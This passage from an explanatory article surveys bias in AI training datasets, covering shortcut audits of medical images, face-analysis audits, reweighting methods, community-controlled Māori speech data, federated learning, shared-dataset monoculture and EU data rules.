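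The repair also had little effect on the part of ImageNet that most researchers use, because only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Twelve students from one university department decided for every user what counts as offensive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and change over time, and planned to let users report further categories.

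### Checking a dataset before training

Another advantage of a shared dataset is that one check for a given task can serve everyone who trains on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that checks datasets for possible shortcuts. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a dataset that combines pictures from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic often puts a ruler beside the lesion, so a model can learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

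G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = uncertainty about the diagnosis − uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known

If half the pictures show cancer, and rulers appear in all of those and no others, knowing whether a picture contains a ruler removes all uncertainty about whether it shows cancer. If rulers are equally common in both halves, it removes none. Detectability measures how well a program can infer the attribute from the picture alone. Because a model can only exploit an attribute it can detect, a likely shortcut scores highly on both measures.

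Measuring detectability takes some care because, if older patients have more cancers, a program could guess a patient's age by recognising the cancer. G-AUDIT can prevent this by training one program on the cancerous lesions and another on the benign ones.

The table shows the scores for a public collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
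| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A picture's size probably indicates which camera or clinic it came from. Programs could still infer the original size after the team resized every picture to the same dimensions.

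To estimate the possible harm, the team added an artificial mark that was as strongly linked to the diagnosis as these attributes were. They then tested models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The models' scores fell by about 0.2, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a worst case, since real shortcuts are harder to detect and not always misleading.

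The collection may still serve people with dark skin poorly, even though skin colour has a utility of zero. Utility measures an attribute's association with the diagnosis, not the number of examples, so a dataset with only five dark-skinned patients could get the same score. The tool can test only attributes that someone has recorded, and an expert still has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate clue.

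A low score for race or sex also doesn't rule out demographic bias. Drenkow and colleagues also checked 5,201 passages from medical records that models use to detect stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But in those records, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore still treat patients differently by sex or race.

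### Products that improved after an audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested whether public criticism had improved the three face-analysis products audited in *Gender Shades*. In August 2018 they ran the same portraits through updated versions of those products and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier study had not covered.

| Error rate (%) | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
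|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | – | 31.4 | – | 8.7 |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 | – | 6.6 |

All three original companies had greatly reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates close to the original companies' starting rates, which suggests that being named made a difference. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier, so the results do not show how much the new data contributed. The companies also knew which test they had failed, so some of the improvement may be specific to portraits like those in the test.

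These companies repaired their products separately but had a test set in common. A shared test can therefore expose a gap even if every developer trains on different data.

Sony AI's FHIBE, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a newer test set of this kind. It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave consent, received payment, described their own ancestry and pronouns, and can withdraw their pictures. Some of the models the team tested were less accurate for people who use "she/her", and the team traced part of the gap to those people's more varied hairstyles. A developer can act on that finding more easily than on an unexplained gap between the sexes.

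FHIBE is far too small to replace a web-scale training set, and its terms restrict its use for training. It also averages only about 24 people per country, too few for a reliable accuracy figure for most countries.

### Giving some examples more weight

A developer who cannot add examples can change how much the existing ones count. In reweighting, the training program multiplies each example's loss by a chosen number before averaging. If a group supplies 1 per cent of the examples, giving each of them a weight of 99 gives the group as much influence as everyone else combined.

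At each step, worst-group training calculates the average loss for each group, raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, and updates the model. It therefore aims for the lowest possible loss in the worst-off group rather than the lowest overall average.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on celebrity photographs, few of which showed blond men. The model had to classify whether each person's hair was blond. With ordinary training, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time overall but only 47.2 per cent of the time for the group with the lowest accuracy. Worst-group training raised the lowest group accuracy to 88.9 per cent and lowered overall accuracy to 92.9 per cent.

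Worst-group training needs a group label for every training example, which many datasets lack. The team's own method trains a model normally, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. This reached 81.1 per cent accuracy for the worst-off group and 88.0 per cent overall, using group labels only on a smaller set to choose settings. However, such a method may also give extra weight to mislabelled examples.

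*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) showed that training a model to favour the worst-off group can fail when the model is large. A large model can memorise its training data, so its loss on that data is close to zero for every group and there is no worst-off group to favour. The method worked well only when the researchers also prevented memorisation, for instance by stopping training early.

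The results for medical images are less encouraging. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2022) compared nine methods. Those designed to help the worst-off group did no better than simply balancing the data, and those that made results more equal across groups did so by making them worse for everyone. Reweighting a dataset also cannot help a group that has no examples in it.

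### A dataset that its speakers control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe its Māori-language recordings. In 2018 it asked speakers to read sentences aloud on a website, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. According to Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku Media used, the broadcaster's system now transcribes Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and mixed Māori and English speech with 82 per cent.

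Te Hiku keeps control of the recordings and has refused to hand them to outside companies. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and requires that any use benefit Māori people. If the speakers had contributed to an open dataset instead, any company could have used their voices to build a product and sell it back to them.

Local control also lets people choose categories that make sense where they live. Alderman and colleagues point out that tribe or caste may matter more than race in some countries, and that merging datasets can force curators to combine groups into broader ones.

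The accuracy figures do not show whether Te Hiku's system is better than one trained on pooled data would be. The project also had advantages that many communities lack, including its own engineers and an archive of broadcasts. A community dataset still has a curator, and if most of its volunteers speak one dialect, the software may work badly for speakers of another.

### Federated learning

Hospitals that cannot share patients' records can still train a model together. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) set out the standard method, called federated learning, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

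1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back the new parameters but keeps the records.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters and sends out the result.
5. They repeat the process until the model stops improving.

The average in step 4 usually depends on how many records each hospital has:

new parameter = (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + …) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

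Here *n*₁ is the first hospital's number of records and *p*₁ is its value for the parameter. A rural clinic with 100 of the network's 10,000 records has 1 per cent of the weight, about the same as if all the records were on one machine. The records stay where they were collected, but the method still produces a single model, so a patient it misdiagnoses at one hospital will get the same wrong answer at the others.

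Federated learning can still reduce under-representation by including people whose records would otherwise be unavailable. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022), Pati, Baid and colleagues trained a single model on scans of 6,314 patients with a rare brain tumour, from 71 sites on six continents. Compared with a model trained on public data, it was 33 per cent better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would remove. This is good evidence for including more hospitals, but not for keeping models different, since the sites all contributed to one model.

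### Separate datasets with the same gaps

Two teams that collect data separately may end up with similar data. In the comparison by Basu and colleagues, the most common countries in Google's own collection of captioned pictures were nearly the same as those in two collections made from Common Crawl.

In another sense, web datasets are easy to tell apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a model to identify which of three large image collections a picture came from. It was right 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Two of the three were Conceptual Captions and DataComp, which Basu and colleagues also compared. Datasets can therefore be recognisably different and still leave out the same countries. A developer who doesn't want every model to fail on the same people needs curators who gather data from different people, which a second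 crawl of the same web may not do.

Separate datasets are also smaller, and a group may get better results from a small share of a large dataset than from a small dataset of its own. Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how many chances people have. Suppose three banks share a large dataset and use one model, so that the same 5 per cent of good applicants are rejected by all three. With smaller separate datasets, each bank's model might reject 10 per cent of good applicants, with 2 per cent rejected by all three. Good applicants who can apply to all three banks would then be more likely to get a loan than under the shared model, but those who can apply to only one would be less likely to.

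Someone who can apply to every bank is better off with separate datasets, because the chance of getting no loan falls from 5 to 2 per cent, but the shared dataset is better for someone who has time for only one application. Most patients are like the person making one application, since they get one reading of an X-ray and have no reason to ask for another if they are told they are healthy.

### What several models can learn from one dataset

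Kleinberg returned to the subject in November 2026 with Lee Cohen and Omer Reingold. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether developers who share a dataset can produce accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on whether a model fails because the dataset happens to contain nobody like that person or because of random choices during training, such as the parameters' starting values.

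Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual career, and several banks train on the same random sample of 1,000 people. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample misses the group, and training more models on it will not help. To bring the chance below 0.1 per cent, the sample has to be about seven times as large. The paper proves that, whatever training method the developers use, the amount of data may have to grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of joint failure to γ.

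This result is less favourable to separate datasets than it may seem, because the protection comes from the total number of people sampled. If seven banks each draw a separate sample of 1,000, the chance that all seven miss the group is under 0.1 per cent. If they pool those samples into one dataset of 7,000, the chance that it misses the group is the same. Pooling also has an advantage, because if the samples include even one member of the group, that person will be in every bank's training data.

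When failures come from random choices in training, the same dataset can produce models that fail on different people. The paper's guarantee applies to training methods that are "pointwise replicable". With its random choices fixed, such a method will nearly always give a particular person the same answer, whichever sample it trains on. Suppose the method is wrong about that person with probability *q*, and two samples lead to different answers with probability at most ρ. If developers train *k* models on one sample, making fresh random choices each time, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples

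chance that all *k* models are wrong ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

The proof treats each set of random choices as having a usual answer for the person. A set that is usually wrong is wrong more than half the time, so if *q* is 5 per cent, at most 10 per cent of the sets can usually be wrong. On most samples, few sets give an answer other than their usual one. If ρ is 0.01, the limit for five models is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, for at least 90 per cent of samples.

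Methods this consistent need a lot of data, and the amount grows at roughly 1/ρ² or faster. The paper concludes that, for a handful of models, giving each one a separate sample is more efficient. It also describes a case where splitting a fixed amount of data helps. The guaranteed limit on joint failure for two models trained on separate halves is lower than the limit on failure for one model trained on all the data and used twice. The improvement is only a logarithmic factor, and it requires correct labels and a rule the models can learn.

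A shared pretrained model can undo some of the benefit of separate datasets. In an invented example, half of the available pretrained models lead to errors about a certain person 2 per cent of the time, and the other half do so 18 per cent of the time. If three companies each choose a model at random, all three will be wrong about that person 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³). If they share one randomly chosen model, the figure rises to about 0.3 per cent ((0.02³ + 0.18³) ÷ 2).

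All these results assume that samples are drawn at random from the people the models will serve. If a curator's rules exclude a group, a larger sample collected under the same rules will never include it. Only a curator with different rules can include that group, which is a better argument for separate datasets than the one based on the chance omissions the paper analyses.

### The costs of being included

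Correcting a dataset usually means collecting more information about people who are already at a disadvantage. In 2019 IBM released almost a million photographs of faces, taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr and intended to make face recognition fairer. NBC News found that people in the pictures did not know IBM had used them. Later that year the *New York Daily News* reported that a Google contractor had sent workers to offer people with dark skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Some of the workers said their managers had told them to hide the purpose of the scans.

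Greater accuracy can be unwelcome. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), Nabil Hassein argues that Black people have no reason to want the police to recognise them more easily. One reply is that police already use these programs, and a program that is worse at telling Black faces apart will lead officers to more innocent people. Hassein's objection applies most strongly to systems that track people and much less to those that diagnose disease.

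Inclusion also takes work, much of it unpaid. The STANDING Together project asked people around the world to vote online on its recommendations for health data, with 194 participants in the first round and 106 in the second. It offered them no compensation for these rounds, though patient representatives were paid for attending the final meeting. Curators who rely on volunteers to find their mistakes will mostly hear from people with time to spare.

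### What standards and laws require

The STANDING Together recommendations are voluntary, although funders and regulators can make them compulsory. Alderman and colleagues list 29, with 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for those who use them. The project addressed the two groups separately because a dataset's biases depend partly on its use. Creators should say where the data came from, which groups are missing and why, and how many people are recorded as "unknown" or "other". They should also name any purposes the dataset should not be used for. If individual details could identify or endanger someone, creators should publish only totals for each group.

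The European Union's AI Act also sets binding requirements for data based on their intended use. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or assessing credit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, the current text requires training and test data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose, "sufficiently representative", and as accurate and complete as the developer can make them. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system is intended to be used on, and reflect the places and settings where it is intended to be used. Developers must look for, and take steps to correct, biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights.

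"Sufficiently representative" does not mean proportional to the population, and the article sets no minimum share for any group. Developers can meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so a company could add local records to a shared collection that would fail by itself. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

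Looking for bias often requires information about ethnicity or health, which European privacy law restricts. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, which dealt with this conflict. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The permission now also covers developers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use them, but does not require them to check for bias.

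The EU's data-protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the use of sensitive data to correct bias remain limited to what is "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes that condition. It also requires developers to delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and forbids them to give other parties access to it. These conditions seem to prevent companies from using this permission to build a shared test set labelled by ethnicity. Each company would have to gather its own test set, or find people who consent to wider use, as Sony did for FHIBE.
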